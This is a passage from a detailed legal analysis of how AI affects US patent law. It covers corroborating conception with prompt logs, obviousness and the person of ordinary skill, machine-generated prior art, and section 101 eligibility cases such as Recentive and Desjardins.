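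The advantage has limits. A company that wants to buy or license the patent can ask for proof before it pays. The owner may also have to show who invented what in a derivation proceeding, in which one applicant accuses another of taking the invention. In a lawsuit, the challenger can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which is how Lin and Huang came to light.

When inventors have to prove conception, courts require evidence beyond their own testimony because conception happens in the mind. This is preferably a document from the time that would let a skilled person make the invention. Burroughs Wellcome had its draft application, which Mayer said was not itself the conception and only supported the inventors' account of it. Mayer also thought that a successful experiment could corroborate conception, but Lourie disagreed because he thought the evidence should be independent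 of the inventor.

A log of prompts and outputs is an unusually detailed record, but what it proves depends on the order of events. A prompt such as "propose an additive that keeps paint from freezing" shows only that the chemist had a goal, even if its time stamp is reliable. If her ingredients and ratio appear in a prompt before they appear in any output, the log is good evidence that she had the idea first. In version 3 the log would weaken her case, because it would show one sentence from her and then the finished mixture, which is close to the clear and convincing evidence that a challenger needs.

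In version 2 the log would be incomplete, because it would show the 40 candidates but not why she rejected most of them. Companies tend to keep the successful design and throw the alternatives away, but IPWatchdog advises them to keep the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. An engineer can show that she understood the invention by explaining why one candidate should work and the others should not.

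IPWatchdog also recommends that the inventor write a dated statement at the time of the invention, describing the solution and what the AI system did and did not contribute. The statement is useful only if it is honest. If the chemist wrote that she had worked without help and the log showed otherwise, she would be worse off than if she had written nothing.

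## Whether AI makes more inventions obvious

A chemist who conceived her mixture can patent it only if it was also nonobvious. Under the manner-of-invention clause, her own use of a model doesn't make the mixture unpatentable, but a rival can still challenge it by showing that other paint chemists had similar models before her filing date and would have gotten the same answer.

AI can therefore make patents harder to get even for people who never use it. If paint chemists commonly work with a model, the chemist in version 1 of the paint example, who chose her ingredients and ratio herself, faces the same standard as the chemist in version 3, who typed one sentence. Her decision to work unaided doesn't change the standard, because it is part of the manner in which she made the invention.

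Romm notes that obviousness is one of the most often litigated patent requirements. On November 13, 2026, for instance, the Federal Circuit upheld the Patent Trial and Appeal Board's ruling that all the challenged claims in two of Netlist's computer memory patents were obvious (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Obviousness Ruling Against Memory Module Patents*).

### Four findings of fact

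In *Graham*, the 1966 plow-clamp case, the Supreme Court treated obviousness as a question of law that rests on findings of fact. USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them:

1. the scope and content of the prior art;
2. the differences between the prior art and the claim;
3. the level of ordinary skill in the field;
4. any objective evidence that the invention was not obvious, such as strong sales or other people's failed attempts.

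The first finding determines what the ordinary worker knows. Patent law presumes that she knows all the "analogous" prior art, which includes everything in the inventor's own field and anything from other fields that bears on the same problem. In Romm's example, the Federal Circuit compared a treadmill with a folding base to a bed that folds into a wall, because both designs had to support the weight of a folding mechanism. But the same court has treated extracting crude oil and storing refined petroleum products as separate fields.

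The law assumes that the ordinary worker has read everything relevant, which no real person has done. Romm calls this worker "a strange creature" who has superhuman knowledge but only ordinary skill and creativity. One of the main advantages of an AI model, that it has read far more than any chemist, therefore changes the legal standard less than one might expect.

### Predictable combinations and things worth trying

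A claim lacks novelty only if a single piece of prior art contains every part of it. For obviousness, an examiner can combine several pieces, but it can be hard to decide when an ordinary worker would have done so. The Supreme Court addressed this question in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). The patent covered a gas pedal that drivers could adjust to suit their height, with an electronic sensor attached to its fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals and pedal sensors already existed. The Federal Circuit had required a fairly specific teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them, but the Supreme Court found that approach too rigid and held the claim obvious.

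Under *KSR*, a combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it produces only predictable results. An invention may also be obvious because it was "obvious to try". If people need a solution and there are "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions", an ordinary worker has good reason to try them, and success probably reflects ordinary skill. The Supreme Court also said that this worker has "ordinary creativity" and is "not an automaton". The Federal Circuit also requires a reasonable expectation of success, and it reached different results on that requirement in *Pfizer* and *Honeywell*.

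A model can make an invention more obvious under these rules by narrowing a vast number of possibilities to a short list, or by reliably predicting which will work. It can also have the opposite effect if it produces 100,000 suggestions of uneven quality, because that is not a short list and trying them all may be impractical.

### The level of ordinary skill

In *In re GPAC* (1995), the Federal Circuit listed five factors for deciding how skilled the ordinary worker is. None of them is about tools, but AI could affect each one.

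| Factor | How AI tools could matter |
|---|---|
| Type of problems in the field | Workers may solve some problems routinely with a model and still find others hard |
| Earlier solutions to those problems | Published solutions may show workers how to use a model on the next problem |
| Speed of innovation | Rapid progress may be a sign that ordinary workers have powerful tools |
| Sophistication of the technology | Complex equipment and software suggest more capable workers |
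| Education of active workers | Training may include the use of AI |

Courts do not have to use every factor, and in practice the parties often argue about how much education the ordinary worker has. In a dispute between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining oil, Mobil's expert said the ordinary worker had a bachelor's degree and two or three years of experience, while Amoco's expert said the worker had a doctorate and several years of experience. The judge settled on a master's degree. Mobil, which owned the patent, wanted the less educated worker because fewer inventions are obvious to her.

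In a letter to the USPTO, *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, Abbott (2019) proposed a sixth factor, the "technologies used by active workers". Courts can arguably consider these technologies already, but the new factor would make that explicit. A chemist's master's degree is a poor measure of what she can do if she also has software that predicts how molecules behave.

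The Federal Circuit used to include the inventor's own education among the factors for determining the level of ordinary skill. It has since become wary of this because real inventors range "from ignorant geniuses to Nobel laureates", and the USPTO's examination manual omits it. The same reasoning applies to the inventor's own software. If only one company has a powerful model, the ordinary worker in its field does not have it, and the company can patent things that were easy for it to find.

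A tool must also have been in use by the time the applicant filed. The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) proposes counting the AI tools that people in the field could get and frequently used at that time. It would also require proof that the model's training data included no later information. That condition is sensible because a model trained after the chemist's patent became public might repeat what the patent says. Courts often decide these cases many years after filing, when tools that were once rare may be common, and a judge could easily forget how recent that change was.

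### Abbott's inventive machine

In the law-review article *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott argues that once people in a field routinely use machines that can invent, such a machine should replace the person of ordinary skill as the standard for judging obviousness. An invention would then be patentable only if it would not have been obvious to the machine.

He expects this to happen in stages. At first, AI helps human researchers, and his sixth factor is enough to account for it. Then machines that invent become the usual means of research for certain problems, such as finding new uses for existing drugs. The USPTO would apply the machine standard to those problems and keep the human one elsewhere, perhaps using the narrow subclasses it already sorts patents into. If AI later matched people at every intellectual task, the machine standard would apply in every field.

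The argument for making obviousness easier to find is mainly economic. A patent raises prices and restricts competition, which is worthwhile if the public gets an invention it would otherwise have lacked. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court warned that patents on advances that "would occur in the ordinary course without real innovation" slow progress. If anyone in the field can get the same result by asking a widely used AI system, the advance would occur in the ordinary course, and keeping the old standard would mean granting monopolies for routine work.

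Under Abbott's standard, some inventions would still qualify for patents. A person might have an unusual insight that the machines could not easily reproduce, or a company might build a better machine than everyone else's. Abbott thinks the most likely route would be access to non-public data. But the standard would rise as machines improved, and he accepts that everything may eventually be obvious to them, which would end patents in their present form.

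This conclusion would be less alarming if patents served only to encourage invention, since nobody would need that encouragement. It is more troubling for drugs because of the expense of clinical trials, which de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman pointed to. Trials cost as much for an obvious drug as for a nonobvious one. Abbott suggests that incentives other than patents could bring obvious drugs to market.

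Judges would also struggle to decide what is obvious to a machine, which is harder to imagine than what is obvious to a chemist. Abbott therefore suggests testing whether a standard AI system could reproduce the invention with sufficient ease. This would be more objective than asking a judge to imagine what a hypothetical person would think, but someone would have to choose the model, write the prompt and decide how many attempts to allow. An examiner who has read the chemist's claim may write a prompt that leads the model to her answer. If her mixture appears in one of 1,000 attempts, the model has reproduced it, but not easily.

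The proposal also depends on knowing who uses these machines. Abbott would require applicants to disclose when an AI system did the work of an inventor, and the USPTO would add up the answers for each field. Using the totals to set a general standard would not violate the manner-of-invention clause, because no applicant would lose a patent because of her own answer. But since *Thaler*, an applicant who admits that an AI system conceived her invention also admits that she may have no right to a patent. Few would disclose this unless Congress also adopted Abbott's proposal to allow AI systems as inventors.

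The totals could mislead even if everyone were honest, because people who apply for patents are not a random sample of their field. Abbott himself writes that one should not infer the characteristics of ordinary workers from those of inventors. A figure might be high only because the leading companies had adopted AI first.

### Keeping the human standard

In *Putting the Person in PHOSITA*, Romm replies to Abbott and others that courts should treat AI like any other tool. If people in an industry use it widely, courts and the USPTO should assume that the ordinary worker has used it too. The worker remains a person, and the existing test already follows changes in industry practice, so a new one is unnecessary.

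The best argument for keeping the human standard is that the test has handled earlier tools well. Today's engineer has far more education and better instruments than an eighteenth-century engineer, and courts raised the level of skill while still treating the ordinary worker as a person who uses tools such as slide rules and computers. The human standard also allows for differences between fields, since a drug chemist may use AI every day while a furniture maker never does.

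Romm thinks that replacing the person with a machine could lead to refusing patents on deserving inventions and granting some on obvious ones. For example, suppose most battery researchers use an inventive machine that is poor at one kind of problem. A judge who assumes the machine is brilliant at everything would refuse a patent on a battery that no ordinary researcher could have designed, with or without the machine.

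Abbott and Romm disagree less than their titles suggest. Abbott first considers the technologies that workers use, which is close to Romm's approach. He also concedes that the result is the same whether the standard is an inventive machine or an ordinary person using one. He prefers the machine because it makes clear whether the person or the machine is doing the inventing. That is a matter of labels, and it seems a weak reason to change a test that judges know how to apply.

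The remaining disagreement is over how much creativity to attribute to the person of ordinary skill. She is usually described as someone who does not set out to innovate, but that description no longer fits if she has a tool that can produce innovations. Romm accepts that the existing standard might be inadequate if AI reached human-like intelligence. That possibility was distant in 2021, but it is harder to dismiss now that general-purpose models design proteins.

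Courts could address this without fully adopting either proposal. They could assume that the ordinary worker uses the field's usual models in the usual way, then ask what output she would have gotten and whether she would have trusted it. She would not need to be creative herself. This approach keeps Romm's human standard, but a claim could still fail because a commonly used machine would have supplied the answer, as Abbott wants.

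The choice may also matter less in court than in law reviews. Romm cites the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg, who argued in 2004 that the ordinary worker "sits on the sidelines" once a court has decided what prior art to consider, and that the judge then makes the final decision. If so, evidence about what suggestions a chemist would have gotten from a model may be more useful than an abstract finding about the chemist's level of skill.

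### What the USPTO asked and what it heard

The USPTO asked about AI and ordinary skill as early as 2019. When it asked in 2023 what to study next, some commenters wanted it to treat an AI system's contribution to an invention as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant proved otherwise. The agency cited the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) as examples. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the manner-of-invention clause, because it would put an applicant at a disadvantage for using AI herself, regardless of what others in her field could do.

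The USPTO's request for comments of April 30, 2024, contained 15 questions. The agency asked whether the "person" of ordinary skill has to be human, how examiners should find out which AI tools are in common use, and how to judge a reasonable expectation of success when a model's output is unpredictable. It also asked about prior art that no human had written or checked. It took no position on any of them. USPTO (2024) announced a public listening session for July 25, and written comments were due on July 29.

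In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA argued that AI had already raised the level of skill in some fields and would do so in more. It wanted examiners to look at how each field uses AI, and did not repeat the idea of a presumption. It thought the "person" need not be human, but that this hardly mattered because a human with AI tools is more skilled anyway. It suggested that examiners learn about those tools through existing programs, such as the one that sends them to visit companies.

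The Intellectual Property Owners Association, which represents companies that own patents, accepted that AI might raise the level of skill. But it wanted examiners to keep judging obviousness by the human mind of an ordinary worker, and to understand a model's attributes before assuming that the worker would have used it.

The two associations disagreed most clearly about prior art from other fields. CCIA said that AI is good at connecting distant subjects, so examiners should be able to draw on more of them, provided there is reason to think AI would make the particular connection. It said a system for modeling semiconductors might well use information about metals but would be less likely to use information about making paint. The Intellectual Property Owners Association answered that making distant documents easier to find does not give anyone a reason to look for them. Abbott would eventually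 drop the requirement that prior art be analogous.

The owners' argument is sound for a search engine, which returns documents about whatever the user asked, but weaker for a language model. A chemist who asks how to stop paint from freezing may get an answer that draws on aircraft de-icing fluid, without deciding to read about aircraft. If ordinary chemists routinely get such answers, the connection between the two fields is within their ordinary skill.

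Both associations told the USPTO that Congress did not need to change the statute. The agency does not appear to have issued guidance on these questions by late 2026, and its later guidance on AI has concerned inventorship and eligibility. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) describes the agency's general approach to examination in May 2026 as favorable to patents, but warns that courts are free to take a stricter view. An applicant who gets a patent easily now could therefore lose it later if a defendant presents evidence of the tools that everyone in the applicant's field was using.

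### One protein or the whole search

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed proteins intended to bind five targets. Specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), which summarizes a report in *Nature*.

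Suppose ordinary protein engineers have such a tool, and one of them makes 20 designs for a target. Each design has an 89% chance of failing. If the trials are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.89^20, or about 10%, so the chance of at least one success is about 90%.

An engineer who picked one design would have no reasonable expectation that it would bind, but she could be fairly confident that one of the 20 would. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on whether obviousness is judged for the single design or for the whole search.

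CCIA's analogy to a die favors looking at the search. Nobody can predict the next roll, but anyone can predict that it won't be a seven and that each face will come up about equally often over time. CCIA argues that an unpredictable tool can likewise succeed predictably, and that the test should be how likely the output is to succeed if someone uses it. For one of these proteins, that likelihood is only 11%, so the result of CCIA's test depends on whether the "output" is one design or all 20.

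The better approach is to start with the claim. If the engineer claims any protein that binds the target, any of the 20 designs that binds it would fall within her claim. An ordinary worker could have expected at least one to work, so it is right to consider the whole search, and the claim is probably obvious.

If she claims one particular protein, the 90% figure shows only that an ordinary worker would probably have found some protein that binds. Another laboratory running the same search might get 20 entirely different designs. Section 103 bars a patent only if the *claimed* invention would have been obvious, and this calculation doesn't show that her protein would have been. *Pfizer* was different because the acids came from a published list, so anyone who worked through the list would have reached the salt Pfizer claimed.

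A good objection to this answer is that if any competent laboratory can produce a binding protein whenever it wants one, a patent on each protein rewards routine work, which the nonobviousness requirement is supposed to prevent. But a patent on one protein does limited harm if rivals can easily make another that works as well. The harm is greater if a company patents thousands of them, or if its protein has already passed clinical trials and a substitute would need its own.

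The 90% figure also depends heavily on the assumption that designs succeed or fail independently, but some targets are probably harder than others. Suppose that designs for half of all targets never work, and designs for the other half work 22% of the time. The average is still 11%, but 20 designs for a target chosen at random would have only about a 50% chance of producing a success. A challenger would need the success rate for targets like the one in the patent, not a general average.

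Judging obviousness by the whole search also requires a limit. A tool that succeeds about once in 870 attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts, so almost anything could be obvious to someone with a large enough budget. The natural limit is the number of designs that ordinary workers in the field would routinely have tested before the filing date. Testing 20 proteins is modest, and in some fields testing 2,000 may be as well. Michel's remark in *Pfizer* that routine work can be expensive suggests cost alone would not determine whether testing is routine.

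Finally, a company's report about its own models shows what the technology could do in November 2026. It does not show that ordinary protein engineers were using the technology then, and it is not evidence of what they could do in 2023.

### The chemist who typed one sentence

The chemist in version 3 probably loses on inventorship. If a court did accept her as the inventor, a rival might argue that the mixture was obvious because she got it so easily.

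He cannot win by showing her prompt log alone, because under *Otsuka* her own route to the invention does not count. The log might still tell him which model to investigate. To make his case, he would have to show that:

- paint chemists commonly used models of this kind before her filing date;
- they had a reason to ask about freezing, which is easy to show if frozen paint was a known problem;
- they would have gotten her mixture, or something so close that the difference was obvious;
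- they would have had good reason to expect the mixture to work.

The rival could test the third point by giving the same model a plainly worded prompt many times. If the model returns her mixture in 90 of 100 attempts, an ordinary chemist would very likely have seen it, but probably not if it returns 100 different mixtures. The rival would need the version of the model that was available before the filing date, which its developer may have withdrawn.

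For the fourth point, he would need evidence of the model's record with similar questions. If its paint formulas usually work, a chemist has reason to trust the next one. If nine out of ten are useless, she is more like the ordinary worker in *Honeywell*, who could have run the test but had no idea how it would turn out. A confident tone is not evidence that the model's answer is right, because wrong answers can sound confident too.

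The rival should also bring the earlier patents and papers that made the mixture obvious, since the model's private answer to the chemist is not prior art. At a USPTO event in 2022, one panelist questioned how far AI should affect obviousness, since the analysis always starts from earlier documents. The rival would use the model mainly to show that an ordinary chemist would have combined those documents. If nothing public pointed toward the mixture and nobody can explain why the model chose it, the rival's case is much weaker.

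Objective evidence could help either side. If several paint companies had used the same models for years and still sold paint that froze, their failure would suggest that her answer was not obvious. If five other chemists came up with the same mixture in the same month, that would suggest it was obvious. Such coincidences may become more common when people in a field ask the same few models similar questions.

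If the rival succeeds, the chemist in version 1 loses too, even though she never asked a model for the mixture. The public gains little by giving her 20 years of control over the mixture if everyone in the field could have had it by typing a sentence into a model, though denying her a patent may seem harsh.

### Machine-written prior art

AI can also affect obviousness by adding to the prior art. *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy 2021) describes two projects that use software to publish huge amounts of text in the hope of blocking other people's patents. The website All Prior Art tries to "algorithmically create and publicly publish all possible new prior art". The company Cloem sells a similar service and has used computers to compose text for thousands of patent claims.

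Companies have long published inventions to stop rivals from patenting them. The public usually benefits, because it gets a useful description and nobody gets a monopoly. Yordy argues that mass publication is different, because the public learns nothing from a line of text if neither a person nor the AI system has identified it as describing a valuable invention. Yet the same line could later prevent a real inventor from patenting the invention, and she might then keep it secret or not develop it.

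Suppose All Prior Art had published ten million random paint mixtures, including the chemist's, before she filed. Whether the list counts against her would depend on the answers to three questions.

#### Could anyone have found it?

A printed publication is prior art only if it was publicly accessible, which means that interested people with ordinary skill could have found it with reasonable diligence. Posting a document online is not always enough. The Intellectual Property Owners Association argues that huge collections of machine-written text often fail this test, because a sensible chemist would not expect to find anything useful there. CCIA, which otherwise accepts machine-written text as prior art, agrees that a huge database may not be accessible if it is badly indexed or if every search returns too many results.

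This is probably the chemist's best defense, but it may weaken over time. CCIA also predicts that AI will make documents easier to find, as printed indexes and the internet did. If an ordinary chemist can use a model to read ten million mixtures and pick out the promising ones, the list becomes more accessible even though its text is the same. A court should still ask what a chemist could have found before she knew the answer, because a lawyer who has the patent will find the exact ratio by searching for it.

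The law presumes that the ordinary worker knows all the relevant prior art. This was always a fiction, but a human had usually written or read each document. The USPTO also asked whether the presumption still makes sense for text that no human has ever reviewed. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA, 2024) responded that existing law could address some of the concerns about machine-written disclosures.

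#### Does it have to work?

An earlier document can defeat a claim's novelty only if it enables the invention, meaning that a skilled person could make the invention from it. This standard is lower than the one for a patent application, because an applicant must also teach people how to use her invention.

Examiners also presume that a published document is enabling, and the applicant has to rebut that presumption. The Federal Circuit confirmed the presumption in *In re Antor Media* (2012). The court held in *In re Morsa* (2013) that if the document is inadequate on its face, the applicant can point that out without providing sworn evidence.

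Yordy would abolish the presumption because random text isn't written with the care that the presumption takes for granted. CCIA sees no reason to treat machines differently, since people also publish things that are untrue. It cites research by the law professor Janet Freilich, who found that about 24% of patents with examples include some that describe experiments nobody had carried out, which patent law allows. CCIA is right that human authorship doesn't guarantee accuracy, but someone who describes an imagined experiment usually has a reason to think it would work, unlike a program that lists every combination.

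The chemist would get little help from the enablement requirement. Anyone who reads the names of her ingredients and their ratio can mix them, so even a random list enables the mixture. But a chemist who sees only the name or a drawing of a new drug molecule may not know how to make it.

Under the lower standard, an accessible list could defeat the chemist's claim to the mixture itself, even if the list never mentions freezing. A claim to a *method* of keeping paint from freezing with that mixture might survive, because a bare list does not disclose the method. The rules for obviousness are looser still. Under the USPTO's manual, examiners can use whatever a document teaches, even if the device it describes doesn't work. But a random list teaches very little, because it gives a chemist no more reason to choose one mixture than any of the other 9,999,999.

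#### Does it need a human author?

Section 102 does not require prior art to have a human author. Congress defined an inventor as an "individual", but did not use that word for the author of a printed publication, and it added a broad category for anything "otherwise available to the public". CCIA concludes that machine-written text counts as prior art on the same terms as any other text. That reasoning covers a useful article about paint that a model wrote and chemists might learn from.

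Patent applications that name only an AI system as inventor may be an exception. An earlier application can count as prior art from its filing date, before the public could read it, but only if it "names another inventor", and these applications arguably do not. Once the USPTO or a foreign patent office publishes one, however, it counts as prior art like any other publication, so Thaler's applications could block later patents on the same container even though he could not patent it himself.

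Yordy would add a requirement that a document can count as prior art only if someone or something conceived the invention it describes. This would exclude random text but allow AI systems to contribute real knowledge. It would also match the conception requirement for patents.

The proposal would be difficult to apply. A chemist who wanted to disqualify a document as prior art would have an incentive to question whether its author understood it, and examiners would have to investigate what a stranger understood or how someone else's software worked. Congress wrote the manner-of-invention clause partly to end that kind of inquiry for inventors. Prior art, unlike a patent, serves to protect what the public already has, and a clear, working formula is just as useful to a paint company whether or not its author understood it. A stricter approach to public accessibility would exclude most nonsensical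 documents without requiring anyone to decide whether software understood its output.

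## Whether the use of AI affects eligible subject matter

Machine-written text can count as prior art against a patent, but whether anyone can patent such text, or a method of producing it, depends on eligibility under section 101. Lawyers use "eligible" in two senses. When the Federal Circuit left open in *Thaler* whether AI-assisted inventions are "eligible for patent protection", it meant whether people can patent them at all. The narrower sense, under section 101, concerns only what kind of thing a claim covers. Eligibility in this sense is rarely a problem for a paint additive that a chemist found with AI, but it often is for a claim to a method of using AI.

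### A mixture that came from a model

The four categories in section 101 describe things and procedures, not the ways people discover them. A process is a series of steps, and a machine is a device with working parts. A manufacture is, roughly, an article made by giving materials a new form, and a composition of matter is a combination of two or more substances. The chemist's additive is therefore a composition of matter in all three versions of the paint example. A claim to a method of protecting paint by adding the mixture is a process claim.

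The exceptions also depend on what the applicant claims. Suppose a chemist used a model to search the genomes of soil bacteria and found a natural protein that stops ice from forming. The chemist could not patent the protein as it exists in nature, and neither could someone who found it through ten years of lab work without AI. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court held that locating and isolating human genes did not make them patentable, even though the work took extensive effort.

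In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium that broke down oil, quoting the phrase "anything under the sun that is made by man" from the 1952 committee reports. The Court was distinguishing the bacterium from things found in nature. A chemist's mixture that does not occur in nature meets the same test even if an AI model proposed it, though a challenger might argue that no man made it. An examiner who believes that no human invented the mixture can still reject the claim under section 101's words "whoever invents", but that is an objection about inventorship.

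The chemist doesn't need the manner-of-invention clause to win this point, since nothing in the eligibility test depends on how she found the mixture.

### The two steps of *Alice*

Claims to software are riskier because a program often does arithmetic or office work that people used to do by hand. The test for them comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International et al* (2014). Alice's patents dealt with the risk that only one side of a financial exchange would pay. A computer acting as the go-between kept "shadow" copies of each party's accounts, updated them during the day and allowed only transactions that the party could cover. In the evening, it instructed the banks to carry out the allowed transactions.

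First, a court decides whether the claim is "directed to", or focuses on, a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, found that using a go-between was a long-standing commercial practice and therefore an abstract idea, like the method of hedging financial risk that the Court had rejected in 2010.

If the claim fails the first step, the court looks for an "inventive concept" in the rest of it. Thomas defined this as "an element or combination of elements" that makes the patent significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. The computer in Alice's claims only kept records, obtained data, adjusted balances and sent instructions, which any computer could do. Alice had also claimed a computer system and a storage medium containing the program, and those claims failed too. Thomas reasoned that if they were allowed, a skilled drafter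 could make any idea eligible by mentioning a computer.

He contrasted this with a 1981 case about curing rubber. That process used a well-known equation, but it also constantly measured the temperature inside the mold, which the industry had not been able to do. A computer kept recalculating how much longer the rubber needed. The claim was eligible because it improved an industrial process.

The Court was mainly concerned that a patent on a basic idea would stop others from building on it. It also warned that the exceptions could "swallow all of patent law", since every invention uses some abstract idea or law of nature. The Congressional Research Service reports that the test has made fewer inventions patentable, particularly in software, business methods, medical diagnostics and biotechnology.

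### Generic machine learning in a new setting

The Federal Circuit first applied *Alice* to the use of machine learning in a new field in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). Recentive's software scheduled live events and drew up "network maps", which determine what each television channel shows and when. According to Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the 2022 National Football League season had 272 games and about 200 regional markets, which gave more than a million possible maps each week. Broadcasters had drawn up one fixed map by hand. Recentive's method repeatedly trained a model on data, then updated the map as conditions changed.

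A trial judge in Delaware dismissed Recentive's suit against Fox in 2023, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in April 2025. Recentive argued that its repeated training and real-time updates were technical advances, but the court held that both are inherent in machine learning, as Greenberg Traurig explains. The court also found it irrelevant that nobody had used machine learning for this job before, because limiting an abstract idea to one field does not make it less abstract.

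Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* quotes the court's statement that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology". The court ruled out only claims that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing an improvement to the model.

Recentive asked for a rehearing, and Fed Circuit Blog's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* reproduces the company's complaint that the judges had confused eligibility with novelty and nonobviousness by demanding both a new use and a new model. The complaint has some merit, because one can't tell whether a technique is generic without knowing what people were already doing. But the court's objection would apply even if Recentive were the first to schedule football this way, because the claims, as the court read them, covered using a known tool for a particular job without specifying how to improve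 the tool. *Alice* had already held that an instruction to "apply it with a computer" is not enough to make a claim eligible.

The Federal Circuit refused to rehear Recentive's case in July 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to take it. Recentive had told the justices that its patents did not threaten the use of machine learning in general. That is true, but a broad enough claim could still have stopped every rival from using machine learning to schedule broadcasts.

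If the paint chemist tried to patent her search by claiming a method of giving a language model a list of constraints, asking for mixtures and choosing the best, she would probably lose under *Recentive* unless she had improved the model. Adding a last step of "make the mixture" probably wouldn't save the claim, because conventional steps described in general terms do not supply an inventive concept. The decision would not affect her claim to the mixture itself.

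### Improving how the model works

The USPTO took up the other half of the question in *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025). The application, from researchers at Google DeepMind, addressed catastrophic forgetting, which is a neural network's tendency to lose its skill at one task when it learns a second. Their method estimated how much each of the network's internal values mattered to the first task, then discouraged changes to the important ones while the network learned the second.

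The agency's appeal board had rejected the claims as an abstract mathematical calculation. A review panel that included the USPTO's director, John Squires, overturned that ruling. It found that the method improved how the model itself worked, since one network could keep several skills and the system needed less storage. It also warned against treating all AI inventions as ineligible and thought that novelty, nonobviousness and adequate description were better ways to limit patents. The panel left a separate obviousness rejection in place, so the researchers still did not get their patent.

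*Desjardins* is compatible with *Recentive* because the invention in *Desjardins* improved the network itself, by letting it learn without forgetting, while Recentive used ordinary machine learning to make better schedules. The two decisions differ more in attitude, and Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* describes some tension between the court's approach and the agency's. The USPTO made *Desjardins* binding on its examiners and board in November 2025 and issued memos the next month on eligibility and on the evidence applicants can submit to prove it, but neither the decision nor the memos bind courts.

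In 2026, courts were still rejecting software patents early in lawsuits. *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that the Federal Circuit upheld a judgment for Google and YouTube made on the written pleadings, without a trial. The case concerned advertising, so it is only indirect evidence of how the court will treat AI.

Three rulings from the federal trial court for Northern California are closer to the subject:

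- In March, the chief judge refused to throw out five Sanas.AI patents on translating a speaker's accent. Fuga (2026), in *N.D. California*, reports that he found concrete technical methods in the claims.
- In May, the court held most of Orion Labs' patents on chatbots in group messaging ineligible, but found that a representative claim of one patent was not directed to the abstract idea of translation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).
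- The same month, it dismissed a suit against OpenAI over text-to-video patents, which Bloomberg Law reports it found abstract and without an inventive concept.

The results suggest that using AI does not by itself make a claim eligible or ineligible. A claim is more likely to be eligible if it sets out how the system gets its result than if it mainly describes the result.

### Text that a model writes

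Nobody can patent text as such, whether a person or a model wrote it, because it is not a series of steps, a device, an article or a substance. Copyright is the usual protection for writing, but a federal appeals court held in 2025, in another case that Thaler brought, that a copyrighted work must have a human author.

An applicant cannot get around this by claiming the paper with the words on it, even though paper is a manufacture. Under the printed-matter rule, courts give no weight to the content of printed matter unless it has a functional relationship with the thing that carries it. In *In re Ngai* (2004), an inventor claimed a known kind of laboratory kit with new instructions. The Federal Circuit held that the instructions could not make the kit patentable, because otherwise people could keep patenting an old product by adding new instructions.

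The court reached the opposite result in *In re Miller* (1969). The inventor had put special markings on measuring spoons and cups so that a cook could make a fraction of a recipe without doing the arithmetic. The markings worked together with the volume of the container, so the court had to consider them.

If the paint company printed model-written safety advice on an ordinary can, the advice would not make the can patentable. A scale inside the can showing how much additive to use for the remaining paint would have a better chance, because the scale depends on the can's shape. It would still have to be new and nonobvious.

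The printed-matter rule is usually less of an obstacle for computer code than for an essay, because code makes a machine do something. But code must still pass the eligibility test in *Alice*, where the Supreme Court held claims to a program on a storage medium ineligible.

A method of assembling text by machine is a process, so an applicant can claim it if it passes the same test. The USPTO has allowed some such claims and rejected others. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Pioneer, Specifio, Bags US Patent for Auto-Drafting NLG Technology* (2019) describes a patent on software that turns the stiff language of patent claims into ordinary prose and builds a draft application from it. In an office action that IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* reproduces, an examiner rejected claims to generating a description of a user from the user's data, reasoning that using machine learning to produce text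 is not an inventive concept.

### AI.Law's suit against Eve Legal

A pending lawsuit raises this question. AI.Law, an Ohio company, received a patent in November 2025 called "Method and System for Transforming Data Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Content". According to the ABA Journal's *AI.Law sues competitor Eve Legal for alleged patent infringement*, the patent covers turning unorganized material into formatted legal documents. AI.Law sued Eve Legal, a California rival, in San Francisco on June 17, 2026, alleging that Eve Legal's platform uses the patented method to produce complaints, medical chronologies and other documents.

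Eve Legal asked the judge to dismiss AI.Law's patent suit, arguing that the patent covers little more than using ordinary AI tools to draft legal documents, according to Law360's *Eve Legal Says AI.Law Doc Drafting Patent Invalid*. AI.Law replied that its claims are more technical than that, as Law360's *AI.Law Fights To Keep Patent Suit Alive Against Eve Legal* reports. The judge does not appear to have ruled as of late 2026.

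If Eve Legal's description is accurate, *Recentive* nearly decides the case. Paralegals have long turned boxes of records into chronologies, and a claim to doing that work with a generic model is the kind the Federal Circuit rejected. AI.Law's best answer would be to identify particular steps in its claims that make the software work better, such as a way of organizing the records that reduces a model's errors. AI.Law has some advantage at this stage because a judge considering a motion to dismiss must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the patent could survive now and still fail later.

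World IP Review's *Legal AI tools face off in a watershed patent battle* suggests that the case could set an important precedent. The case would probably have to be appealed first, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

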